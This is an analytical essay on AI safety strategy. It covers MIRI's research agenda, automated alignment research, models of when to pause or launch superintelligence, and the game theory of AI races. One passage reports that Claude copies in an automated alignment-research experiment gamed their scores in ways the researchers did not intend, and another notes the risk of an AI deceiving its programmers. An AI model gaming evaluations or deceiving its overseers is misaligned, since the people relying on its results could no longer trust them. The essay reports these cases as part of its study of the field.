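MIRI tried for years to get the theory done early. Soares and Fallenstein set out its plan in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), which described three challenges: how to make an AI reliably pursue the goals it has, how to specify good goals, and how to make it cooperate when its programmers correct their mistakes. They argued that testing wouldn't be enough, because a superintelligence might act in ways its programmers had never imagined. People would also need to know precisely why it should behave well.

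Soares and Fallenstein wanted theoretical foundations for general intelligence like those that exist for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches a branching tree of possible moves. No computer can build the whole tree, but Shannon's idea explains what practical chess programs approximate.

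One of their problems was logical uncertainty. Someone may know exactly how a complicated machine drops a ball through one of two holes, yet be unable to work out which one it will use. Ordinary probability theory can't describe this uncertainty because it assumes that anyone who knows the machine also knows the outcome. A real AI would be in this position nearly all the time. Another problem, which they called Vingean reflection, was how an AI could trust a smarter successor whose actions it couldn't predict. The AI might want to conclude that the successor is sound because it reasons the same way, but results in logic going back to Kurt Gödel show that a formal system that proves its own soundness is inconsistent.

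MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) graded three years of this work on a scale where 1 meant "limited" progress, 3 modest progress and 5 "sizable" progress.

| Problem | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty, and learning about a world that contains the learner | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Error tolerance (an AI that accepts correction) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
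| Value specification (giving an AI good goals) | 1 | 2 | 1 |

MIRI gave itself these grades, mainly for the importance of each year's best results, so they are a rough guide. Still, researchers clearly did best on the abstract theory of reasoning, where MIRI announced "a major breakthrough" in 2016, and worst on getting an AI to accept correction and have good goals. The weak grades for error tolerance in 2015 and 2016 were also lower than MIRI had predicted.

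In 2017 MIRI began a different, mostly unpublished programme to find new foundations for AI that would be easier to align than systems built with today's machine learning. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quotes Soares as saying that this programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. This was partly because they were moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive. Soares's verdict doesn't cover the 2014 agenda, which some researchers continued to work on.

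Soares couldn't say whether the project had failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the subject was too hard or because the underlying theory was flawed. The failure is therefore weak evidence about serial time. A small group with an unusual approach may make slow progress because the problem takes many steps that must be done in order, because the group is small or because the approach is wrong. Only the first explanation supports Yudkowsky's argument, and we can't tell from the record which one applies.

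In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI said it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about an agreement between governments to halt frontier AI development "for a very long time". Recent language models had impressed some of its researchers more than they expected, and the median forecast in an autumn 2023 staff poll was that AGI was nine years away. Politicians and the public had also taken the danger more seriously than MIRI had predicted. By the end of the year, MIRI (2024) was saying that alignment research, its own and the whole field's, "has gone far too slowly to prevent disaster".

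MIRI accepts the premise that safety research is slow and concludes that everybody else should stop working towards powerful AI. The same premise supports hurrying only for people who think that a halt is impossible and that their own rushed design would be safe.

### Can AI do the safety research?

In the 2013 argument, human thought was the slow step. AI systems think quickly, work around the clock and can be copied, so they could speed up research that depends on insights that must come one after another, as well as work that can be divided. Soares and Fallenstein expected machines to take over much of computer science, but they thought some safety problems were too dangerous to delegate. If an AI has reasons to deceive its programmers, they can't safely ask it to design an AI that won't deceive them.

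In April 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which AI systems did safety research with little human help. The problem was weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model teaches a stronger one. It stands in for a future in which humans have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are. Researchers score a method by the share of the performance gap it recovers:

share recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's full ability − teacher's score).

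According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two of the company's researchers spent seven days improving four promising methods and reached a score of 0.23, where 0 means that the student model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 means that the student reaches its full ability. Copies of the company's model Claude reached 0.97 after five more days and a combined 800 hours of research, at a cost of about $18,000. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* adds that the nine copies each had their own workspace and a deliberately vague starting direction, and shared a forum and a server that scored their attempts.

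That is a large improvement, but the copies worked many more hours. If the two humans worked eight hours a day, they put in about 112 hours in total, a seventh of what the copies did. More importantly, The Decoder reports that the gain disappeared when Anthropic tried the result on a production model. The copies also found ways, some of which Anthropic had not anticipated, to raise their scores without doing what the researchers wanted. The researchers caught this, but it is a mild form of the problem that worried Soares and Fallenstein.

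Anthropic concluded that automated research is already practical on problems whose results can be scored, and that the bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from generating and testing ideas to designing good scoring methods. A poor scoring method can mislead a thousand researchers as easily as one, and a person may take years to notice that it measures the wrong thing.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a broader experiment, in which Claude trained models to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure. For deception, the best method Claude found beat ideas from experienced human researchers. It also worked on a model 4.5 times larger and kept its advantage in a separate audit of long conversations. These results are more encouraging than April's because the improvement held outside the setting where Claude found it. But a model that deceives less on a benchmark may still deceive in a situation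 that no benchmark covers, and Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes measuring the success of alignment research as "enormously challenging".

Capability research has better measurements. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI systems choose experiments and interpret the results on eight AI research tasks. The model under test chose the experiments, and a separate coding agent, the same in every run, ran them on a single chip for up to 40 hours of computing. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best expert attempt as the standard.

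The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A score that took the best expert 40 hours of computing would take a model with this advantage about 17. Jaffe and Sherburn allowed only one experiment at a time, so the saving is in serial time, which Soares thought was scarce. Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Final scores, regardless of the computing used, have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. The recent acceleration is therefore in how quickly models reach a good result, with no sign of it in the quality of their final results.

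The experiments don't show whether AI is helping capability research more than safety research. A share of a performance gap can't be converted into a multiple of computing efficiency. Jaffe and Sherburn also included work on models of human preferences and on resistance to hostile prompts, which many people would call safety research. Both teams chose problems that a computer can score quickly. That choice favours capability research, because much of it consists of such problems. A company can see within days whether a new training method makes a model better at programming, but not whether a method would keep a superintelligence honest.

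Faster AI research also leaves less time for safety research. Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into an existing forecasting model, assuming that the recent trend continues and applies to research at the leading companies. The median date for superintelligence moved about 19 months earlier, from mid-2030 to late 2028. In Soares's example, a 24-month difference was enough to turn success into failure.

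By his numbers, AI removes the bottleneck only if it speeds up the slowest part of safety research by nearly as much as it speeds up everything else. The safety chain takes 25 years and AGI is 26 years away. If AI doubles the speed of both, the theory is ready after 12.5 years and AGI arrives after 13. If it doubles the speed of the safety chain but makes capability research 2.5 times as fast, AGI arrives after 10.4 years, about two years before the theory is ready.

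More copies of a model may not be enough to achieve that. Trammell points out that copies tend to share biases, so a hundred artificial Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He proposes giving increasingly large teams of AI agents the same capability problem for a fixed time, to find out when extra agents stop helping. Running the test on a safety problem as well would directly check what Yudkowsky assumed in 2013, at least for problems that a computer can score.

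### Safety productivity in units of risk

The argument about delay depends on safety productivity, meaning how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe, and nobody has measured it. MIRI graded the importance of its results, and Anthropic measured performance gaps and benchmark scores. No one knows how to convert any of these into a probability that humanity survives, because nobody has observed a superintelligence.

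People have only guesses about this. In reply to Soares, one commenter guessed that doubling the time between understanding roughly how AGI will work and reaching strong superintelligence could be worth 0.5% to 1% of the future's value. Another expected that period to be negative, since people would probably build a superintelligence before they understood it. The 12-month pause described earlier, which stretches an 18-month transition to 30 months, is about three-quarters of a doubling. It would be worth 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points by the first commenter's guess and 35 percentage points by the AI Futures Project's judgments. That difference of fifty times or more is too large to be explained by the two periods not matching exactly.

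## How much danger builds up while the world waits?

Waiting for better safety research makes sense only if the research lowers the risk from AI faster than the wait adds other risks. Whether a 12-month pause would be worthwhile therefore depends partly on how much other risk would build up during it.

State risk is danger that builds up with the time spent in a given condition. Step risk is the danger of making a particular change, however long one waited before making it. A family that lives below a cracked dam and can leave only by an icy mountain road faces both. Every night below the dam adds to the state risk. The drive out is a step risk. Waiting another week doesn't in itself make the drive more dangerous, and the drive may become safer if the ice melts. For humanity, nuclear war and engineered disease are state risks, and launching a superintelligence is a step risk.

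### When waiting stops paying

Suppose that causes other than AI end humanity at a rate of b a year, and that a superintelligence launched after t years would cause an existential catastrophe with probability p(t). Suppose also that a successful launch ends the other dangers. Humanity has to survive both the wait and the launch, so its chance of coming through is

chance = e^(−bt) × (1 − p(t)).

Each year of waiting costs a fraction b of whatever chance of success there is, which is b × (1 − p). It gains whatever the launch risk falls by, which is −p′. Waiting therefore pays as long as

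−p′(t) > b × (1 − p(t)).

Take a launch risk of 20%, a background risk of 0.1% a year, and research that reduces the launch risk at a proportional rate of 10% a year. The first year of waiting removes about two percentage points of launch risk and costs 0.08 points. Later years remove less, because less risk is left. By the time the launch risk is down to 1%, another year would remove 0.1 points and cost 0.1 points, and it is time to launch. In general, if p falls at a proportional rate k from a starting value p₀, the best moment comes when

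p = b/(k + b), after a wait of t = (1/k) × ln(p₀(k + b)/b).

The next table starts from a launch risk of 20% in every row, so launching at once would give humanity an 80% chance.

| Background risk (b) | Safety progress (k) | Launch when AI risk is | Wait | Chance of coming through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 10% a year | 1% | 30 years | 96% |
| 1% a year | 10% a year | 9% | 8 years | 84% |
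| 0.1% a year | 1% a year | 9% | 79 years | 84% |
| 1% a year | 1% a year | Already below 50% | None | 80% |

The acceptable launch risk depends only on the ratio of b to k, so the two middle rows end with the same chance after very different waits. Faster research doesn't always mean a longer wait. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, progress of 50% a year would bring the launch risk down to the acceptable level in about nine years. Very slow progress also favours an early launch, because waiting reduces the launch risk very little. In this example, waiting is pointless if k is below 0.4% a year.

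The rule compares launching now only with waiting a moment longer, so it can go wrong when progress is uneven. Soares's 25-year chain of theoretical work is an example. Suppose the launch risk stays at 20% for 25 years, because nobody can use the theory until it is complete, and then drops to 1%. During those years, waiting another month wouldn't lower the launch risk, so someone following the rule would launch. Waiting the full 25 years would give humanity a 97% chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, instead of 80%.

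A more serious peculiarity of the model is its assumption that superintelligence is the only way to escape the other dangers. If b never falls, humanity is certain to die out eventually if it never launches, so any launch is better than none. With no safety progress at all, the best choice is to launch at once, even at a risk of 99%. But if treaties, vaccines and better early warning reduced the other dangers to a total risk of 10% over the whole future, never launching would give a 90% chance of survival, and a launch at 20% risk would be a mistake.

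### How large is the background risk?

The best-supported figure is for natural disasters. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, cite an estimate that natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes have less than a one in 870,000 chance of driving humanity extinct in any given year. Researchers based the estimate on the long record of natural catastrophes and on how long other mammal species typically survive.

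Human-made dangers have no such record, and the usual figures, including the earlier 8% a century, are based on Toby Ord's personal judgment. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, reads Ord's total for everything except AI as about 6% a century and rounds it up to 10%, or 0.1% a year. Because the 8% and 10% figures both rely on Ord's judgment, their closeness is not evidence that either is right.

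History can't settle how large the risk is. Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for about 80 years without an existential catastrophe, but even if the risk had been 1% in each of those years, the chance of getting through all of them would have been about 45%. We also couldn't have observed the other outcome, because nobody would be here to record it.

A figure for a whole century also doesn't show when the danger comes. If most of it comes from weapons that nobody has invented yet, next year is safer than average, so a short wait adds less than 0.1% risk a year and a wait of several decades may add more. Carlsmith acknowledges that the risk isn't spread evenly over time, and he thinks AI itself may raise it by making biological weapons easier to produce before defences catch up. In the table, raising b from 0.1% to 1% cuts the best wait from 30 years to eight. But if the danger comes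 from AI already in use, that is also a reason to pause earlier, before that AI is built.

A safe superintelligence might not remove all of the background risk. Carlsmith expects it could eventually make civilisation much more secure, but he wouldn't be surprised if the years just after its creation were still dangerous. If it removed only half of the yearly risk at first, launching it a year earlier would avoid only about half a year's worth of that risk.

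Despite this uncertainty, it is fairly clear that a short pause would lower existential risk overall. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, waiting 12 months adds at most 0.1 percentage points. The more modest guess from the reply to Soares, adjusted to a 12-month pause, was that the extra time would lower the risk by 0.4 to 0.7 points, at least four times as much as waiting adds. The AI Futures Project's judgments imply a reduction of 35 points. These guesses differ wildly, but both are larger than the added risk. The conclusion fails if the background risk is several times higher than Ord thinks, or if the extra time doesn't help, as another of Soares's readers expected.

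Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion. He compares the 0.1% yearly risk to civilisation with the yearly death rate of individual people, about 60 million out of eight billion, or 0.75%. He reckons that a year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on whether one wants to minimise the risk to civilisation or to individuals. He thinks that is quite easy to achieve for several years, though maybe not for decades. His argument assumes a pause that everyone observes and that ends when it should.

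He also criticises some supporters of a pause for talking as if it would be worthwhile even at an AI risk of 1% or less, or for wanting something like a formal proof of safety before it ends. The timing rule supports his criticism, because with a background risk of 0.1% a year and progress of 10% a year, waiting should end when AI risk reaches 1%. Waiting for a risk of 0.01% would take 76 years instead of 30 and lower humanity's chance of surviving from 96% to 93%.

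### Does faster growth make the dangerous period shorter?

The timing rule takes the background risk as given, but economic growth and new technology can change it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in the latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that the rate of technological growth that minimises existential risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". They point out that a world which stopped developing technology would still be at risk if dangerous technology already existed, whereas earlier economic models assumed it would be perfectly safe.

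In their 2024 version, the yearly hazard depends on how advanced technology is, and the total danger X is the sum of the hazard over all future time. The chance of surviving is e^(−X). Faster development means less time at each level of technology, so each level adds less to X. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity has to pass through a range of technologies that carry a hazard of 0.1% a year, and that this takes 100 years at today's speed. X is then 0.1, and humanity has a 90% chance of getting through. At twice the speed, it takes 50 years and the chance rises to 95%. If humanity stopped halfway and stayed there, it would have a 37% chance of lasting another thousand years and almost no chance of lasting ten thousand.

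On these assumptions, faster growth can raise the danger for a while and still lower it overall, because the world reaches the dangerous technologies sooner but also moves past them sooner. Faster growth helps only if safer technologies lie ahead. If the hazard never falls towards zero, a catastrophe eventually happens, and a temporary burst of growth does not prevent it.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect a safer future because they see safety as a luxury. A poor society accepts dangerous technology because it gains a lot from more consumption. As it gets richer, it gains less from further consumption and has a more valuable future to lose, so it will give up more for safety. The hazard may therefore rise and then fall as the world gets richer, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve" after the similar one that some economists find in pollution. The prospect of faster growth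 can also make people more careful now, since it gives them more to protect.

The argument assumes that somebody sets sensible policy for everyone. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an early draft, Carl Shulman objected that fear of falling behind or being conquered can drive countries to spend on dangerous technology no matter how rich they are. That seems right, and it matters a lot for AI because rivalry is the usual reason for hurrying. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that if people fix an advanced AI's values before anyone realises that growth is raising the risk, the AI may underestimate the danger and do too little about it.

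Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which acceleration is fatal. Suppose the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor, and the safety factor falls with the square of elapsed time, however fast technology grows. Humanity may survive if technology grows more slowly than in proportion to time, because the total danger is then finite. Faster growth makes the total infinite and survival impossible. This resembles Yudkowsky's argument about serial time, since speeding up everything else gives humanity more dangerous technology at each stage of safety progress.

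Step risk is the danger that comes from developing a technology rather than from having it. In conference slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) give the example of building an AI "with unknown but immediate impact". The hazard depends on the speed of development raised to a power ζ. If ζ is 1, speed has no direct effect on the total risk, because humanity runs the same dangerous experiments on different dates. If ζ is greater than 1, experiments are riskier when they happen close together, which is plausible if people need time to learn from one before starting the next.

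The latest version weighs the two kinds of danger against each other. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, growing too fast may add to overall danger, but the safest growth rate is above zero whenever state risk exists. The newsletter's conclusion that pausing merely increases exposure to danger doesn't follow, because a positive growth rate can still be slower than today's.

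For example, suppose ζ is 2, so that going twice as fast doubles the total step risk and halves the total state risk. If state risk contributes 0.10 to X at today's speed and step risk contributes 0.05, the safest speed is 1.4 times today's. If step risk contributes 0.40 instead, the safest speed is half of today's. The safest speed is positive in both cases, but the world should speed up in the first and slow down in the second.

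The 2024 version also compares speeds for technology as a whole, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that the result doesn't cover changes to one technology at a time. For example, they think that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research. Someone could accept their whole argument and still want to slow AI capability research while medicine, safety research and the rest of the economy carried on.

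### Counting only people alive today

So far the goal has been humanity's survival. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, instead asks when launching superintelligence would give people alive now the longest and best lives. He calls this a person-affecting perspective and contrasts it with an impersonal one, which also counts future generations who may or may not come to exist.

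A death from old age while the world waits is not an existential risk, since humanity continues, but the person who dies loses everything. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette.

His best-known number comes from a very simple calculation. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. A safe superintelligence might cure ageing and keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch kills everyone with probability x and otherwise succeeds, it raises life expectancy when

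(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97%.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would cure ageing. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If it also made each year twice as good, the highest acceptable risk would be 67%.

The 97% figure also comes from comparing a launch now with no launch ever. If people can wait for a safer design, they should accept much less risk. If research removes a tenth of the remaining launch risk each year, Bostrom's formula favours launching immediately only when the risk is below 19%. If research removes half each year, the limit is about 3%.

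Bostrom converts an average of 40 remaining years of life into a death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% a year. Carlsmith thinks this is too high in a way that matters, though he hasn't fully worked out why it differs from his own 0.75%. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day supports Carlsmith's lower rate, since it comes to 62 million a year, or just under 0.8% of the world's population. The difference arises because most deaths come late in life. People can have an average of 40 years left even if few of them die in the next five, whereas a constant rate of 2.5% puts too many deaths early.

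| Launch risk now | Share of it removed each year | Best wait for living people, at 2.5% deaths a year | Best wait for living people, at 0.75% | Best wait for humanity's survival, at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | None | None | 79 years |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 11 years | 29 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years | 7 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 26 years | 170 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9 years | 20 years | 38 years |
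| 50% | 50% | 4 years | 6 years | 8 years |

The first two columns of waiting times use Bostrom's formula and concern individual deaths, while the last uses the timing rule and concerns existential risk. The 0.75% column is more realistic for waits of up to about a decade, but beyond that its waiting times are too long, because today's population would grow older and die at a higher rate.

The choice of whom to count can therefore shorten the wait from 29 years to eight months. But much of that difference comes from the high death rate Bostrom assumes. At the actual rate, even someone who cared only about living people would often want to wait for years.

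### Discounting, risk aversion and the worse off

Bostrom then tests how other assumptions change the best date. In the case with a launch risk of 50%, a tenth of it removed each year, and his 2.5% death rate, the best wait was nine years.

Many people care less about benefits in the distant future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years counts for about 33 years of life now, and today's 40 years count for about 18. A successful launch is then worth less than twice an ordinary life instead of 35 times as much, so there is less reason to hurry and the best wait rises to 11 years.

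If life after a successful launch were also twice as good as life today, the wait would fall to just under seven years. Bostrom finds that this effect has a limit, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy the better life. At this rate of progress, nobody should launch immediately at a risk above about 34%, however good that life would be. A large difference in quality can also reverse the effect of discounting, because impatient people don't want to wait for the better life.

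Risk aversion makes the best wait slightly longer. Few people would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them immediately. Bostrom models this by raising years of life to the power 0.74, a typical figure from health economics, so a life twice as long is only about 1.7 times as valuable. The best wait is then a little over eight years, when the launch would still have a 21% risk of killing everyone. Someone trying to maximise humanity's chance of survival, with a background risk of 0.1%, would wait until the launch risk was below 1%.

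These results average over people whose interests conflict. With the original assumptions, Bostrom's formula gives a best wait of about four months for someone with ten years left to live and nearly 13 years for someone with 60. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from an early launch and may not live to see a late one. Bostrom therefore argues that giving priority to the worse off, as many theories of social policy do, favours an earlier launch.

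How the launch date changes depends on who counts as worse off. If it's people with little life left, the old get extra weight and the date moves earlier. If dying before about 70 is bad but living much longer adds little, the young get the extra weight, and the date moves considerably later because they could lose decades in a failed launch. Bostrom rejects this second view because he thinks people confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it, which a superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that they would risk everyone else's lives to live longer.

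Bostrom recommends moving quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. His recommendation comes from a more elaborate model, in which safety research speeds up once AGI exists. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

### Objections to Bostrom's argument

The paper surprised people who knew Bostrom's earlier work. In *Astronomical Waste*, he counted everyone who might ever live and concluded that safety matters far more than speed. His new paper cites that one as showing that, from an impersonal perspective, even very long delays can be best if they lower existential risk. The two papers address different questions and don't contradict each other, but someone who reads only the newer one could easily think he had changed his mind about existential risk.

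The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, accuses Bostrom of setting up a "motte-and-bailey", in which he could make the bold claim that the world should hurry and, when challenged, retreat to the modest claim that hurrying follows from a particular moral view. Häggström argues that most people care about more than their own future well-being. He himself cares about future generations, a preference that Bostrom's model gives no weight. He also thinks that almost nobody, if asked, would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. Neither Häggström nor Bostrom offers a survey to support the preferences he assumes people have.

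Bostrom's paper states that its analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Replying to similar criticism online, he wrote that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it might be one part of a more plausible view and was worth working out separately. He added that governments already spend far more on living citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but a weaker one of the surgery comparison, which the paper presents without that qualification.

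Häggström's point about consent further weakens the comparison with surgery. A surgeon normally asks the patient before a dangerous operation, whereas a company that launched a superintelligence would be risking the lives of eight billion people. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent first. He doesn't require everyone to agree, since that would amount to a ban.

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Soares and Yudkowsky object to the argument that humanity must gamble now to save the dying. They call "now or never" a false dichotomy and complain that nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure. They would rather speed up medical research with narrow AI and preserve people's brains after death, in the hope that later technology could revive them. They think a superintelligence built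 in a hurry would almost certainly kill the patients it was supposed to save.

The complaint about "now or never" applies to the 97% calculation but not to Bostrom's later models, which allow for waiting. He also agrees that better medicine would justify a longer wait, but he doubts it would come quickly, because new treatments need long trials and must then reach billions of people. In the case with a nine-year wait, cutting the death rate by 90% would lengthen it to 32 years.

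Brain preservation would probably achieve less. Carlsmith points out that even a 50% chance of revival would at most halve a person's risk of permanent death, and he thinks the real chance is well below 50%. If everyone alive did have a 50% chance, the best length of delay in the same example would rise from nine years to 15.

Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom allows the launch risk to be read as the expected fraction of humanity that dies. A commenter on the paper asked readers to imagine a technology that would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% lives of 1,400 years. People who didn't know which group they would be in would have the same life expectancy as with a launch that had a 97% chance of killing everybody. Yet most people would find this technology horrifying. The commenter argued that Bostrom's gamble is even worse for anyone who cares at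 all about the future, because the 3% could have descendants, whereas a failed launch would leave nobody.

Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise, and isn't meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. His later models add considerations it leaves out. He also said there may be moral reasons to treat killing a random part of the population differently from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are the same. The certain deal would leave some people dead and others with enormously long lives, and people who care about equality may object to this even if everyone had the same chance at the start.

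These answers deal with the 97% figure better than with the objection as a whole. The commenter pointed out that the later models also accept high risks. If launching now has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and each year of waiting removes 5% of the remaining risk, the best time to launch in the simplest of Bostrom's timing models is after about nine years, when the risk is still 32%. The difference between the two deals also matters most for existential risk, because survivors could recover from the unimaginable disaster of losing 32% of humanity, but there would be no recovery if everyone died.

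Even a little concern for future generations changes the result considerably. If people in this example were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make the launch safer for later generations, they would wait about 22 years instead of nine, and the chance that the launch killed everyone would fall from 32% to 16%.

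## Should a careful developer race a careless one?

The calculations so far had a single decision-maker, who could wait as long as waiting was worthwhile. A developer with a rival may not have that choice, because the rival can launch first. Each developer's best decision depends on what it expects the other to do.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

In a prisoner's dilemma, police question two suspects in separate rooms. Whatever the other does, each gets a shorter sentence by informing, so both inform, and both spend longer in prison than if they had kept quiet. In a stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter should go for the stag if the other one will, and for a rabbit if not. Hunting the stag together and hunting rabbits separately are both equilibria, meaning that neither hunter gains by changing plans alone. The hunters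 only need to trust each other to reach the better one.

Carlsmith thinks the AI race may be closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is how people often describe it. In his example, your country and a rival can each build a superintelligence. If you build it first, there is a 50% chance of extinction, and otherwise you lead the new global order. If your rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise the rival leads. If neither of you rushes, the chance falls to 10%, and the world that follows is on average somewhere between the one you would lead and the one your rival would.

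Carlsmith doesn't put values on these worlds, but invented values make the logic easier to follow. Suppose extinction is worth 0 to you, leading the world 1, living under your rival's order 0.5, and the outcome in between 0.75. Suppose also that if both countries rush, each is equally likely to finish first.

| Value to you | Rival rushes | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You rush | 0.35 | 0.50 |
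| You hold back | 0.20 | 0.68 |

If your rival rushes and you hold back, you have a 40% chance of surviving in a world worth 0.5, for an expected value of 0.20. Rushing too is better, because you finish first half the time. If your rival holds back, rushing gives you a 50% chance of a world worth 1, for an expected value of 0.50. Waiting gives you a 90% chance of a world worth 0.75, for an expected value of 0.675, so it is better even though nobody is forcing you to do it.

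With these values, you should hold back if you think your rival is at least 46% likely to hold back. Carlsmith warns that predictions of a race can be self-fulfilling. A country that announces that its opponents will obviously race, and races for that reason, gives them a good reason to race.

The game changes if a slower pace reduces the risk only to, say, 40%. Mutual restraint would then be worth 0.45 to you, which is better than a race but worse than rushing ahead alone, so you would be in a prisoner's dilemma. If your rival accepted the same risk estimates, it would still prefer to hold back when you did, because rushing alone would be worth only 0.40 to it. The more careful developer is therefore the first to be tempted to break a mutual pause, since it runs less risk by rushing.

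Carlsmith also considers the possibility of each country's AI failing independently. If both countries rush and humanity has to survive both systems, its chance of survival is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. Even if you value the resulting world at 0.75, rushing is worth only 0.15, less than the 0.20 from staying out. Restraint would then be best whatever your rival did.

A forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, works out where one game turns into the other. It sets the value of nobody building a superintelligence at zero. If winning is worth W, catastrophe costs D, and p is the chance of catastrophe, a country whose rival has paused gains by building only if

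(1 − p) × W > p × D, or p < W/(W + D).

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, building is worthwhile only when the probability of catastrophe, p, is below 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the limit is 1%. The formula doesn't include how bad losing to the rival would be, so fear of losing can't change this game from a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

But fear of losing makes cooperation harder. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20%, and catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a country should pause when it is at least 44% sure that its rival will. If losing is five times as bad, that threshold rises to 71%. A commenter on the post added that leaders who expect a superintelligence to save them from ageing may value winning much more than the post assumes, which would make the game more like a prisoner's dilemma again.

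### The strongest case for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the case for racing before arguing against it. Supporters of racing assume that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it would let one country dominate all others, that a country's safety depends on who gets that power, and that somebody else is racing or soon will be. They add that aligned AGI would bring huge benefits, and that it is better to have them sooner. They also say that slowing AI would slow safety research, because researchers need powerful systems to study and to help with their work, and that AI that improves AI could turn a small lead into a decisive one.

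Much of this is plausible, and the point about safety research is serious. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that aligned AI would address only one of several independent dangers. Misuse and war between rivals would remain possible, and people could gradually hand over power to machines until they no longer controlled their own institutions. Reducing these dangers takes laws and negotiations, which faster AI can't speed up much.

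They also point out that many safety researchers work on tests that show when a system is dangerous. Such tests are of little use to a developer that must keep going to stay in the race even when a system fails one. A country that races to give its safety researchers better systems may therefore be unable to act on what they discover.

To summarise their argument, they adjust the payoffs in a simple game between two countries. The numbers show only the order of preference.

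| Value to one country | It races alone | Neither races | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the extra risks | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma and the bottom row is a stag hunt. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum chose these payoffs to illustrate their argument, so the table can't prove that the real game has changed. In every row, a country whose rival races does better by racing too (1 or 2) than by staying out (0). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether this is right, since extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival, and they take no position on what to do about a rival that will race whatever happens.

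They do suggest that countries could deter a racer by threatening to sabotage its data centres. This might delay the racer, but they admit that it could lead to military escalation, and a conflict over data centres could turn nuclear. Their argument is therefore more convincing against starting a race than against joining one that a rival will never leave.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of the race. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

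A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

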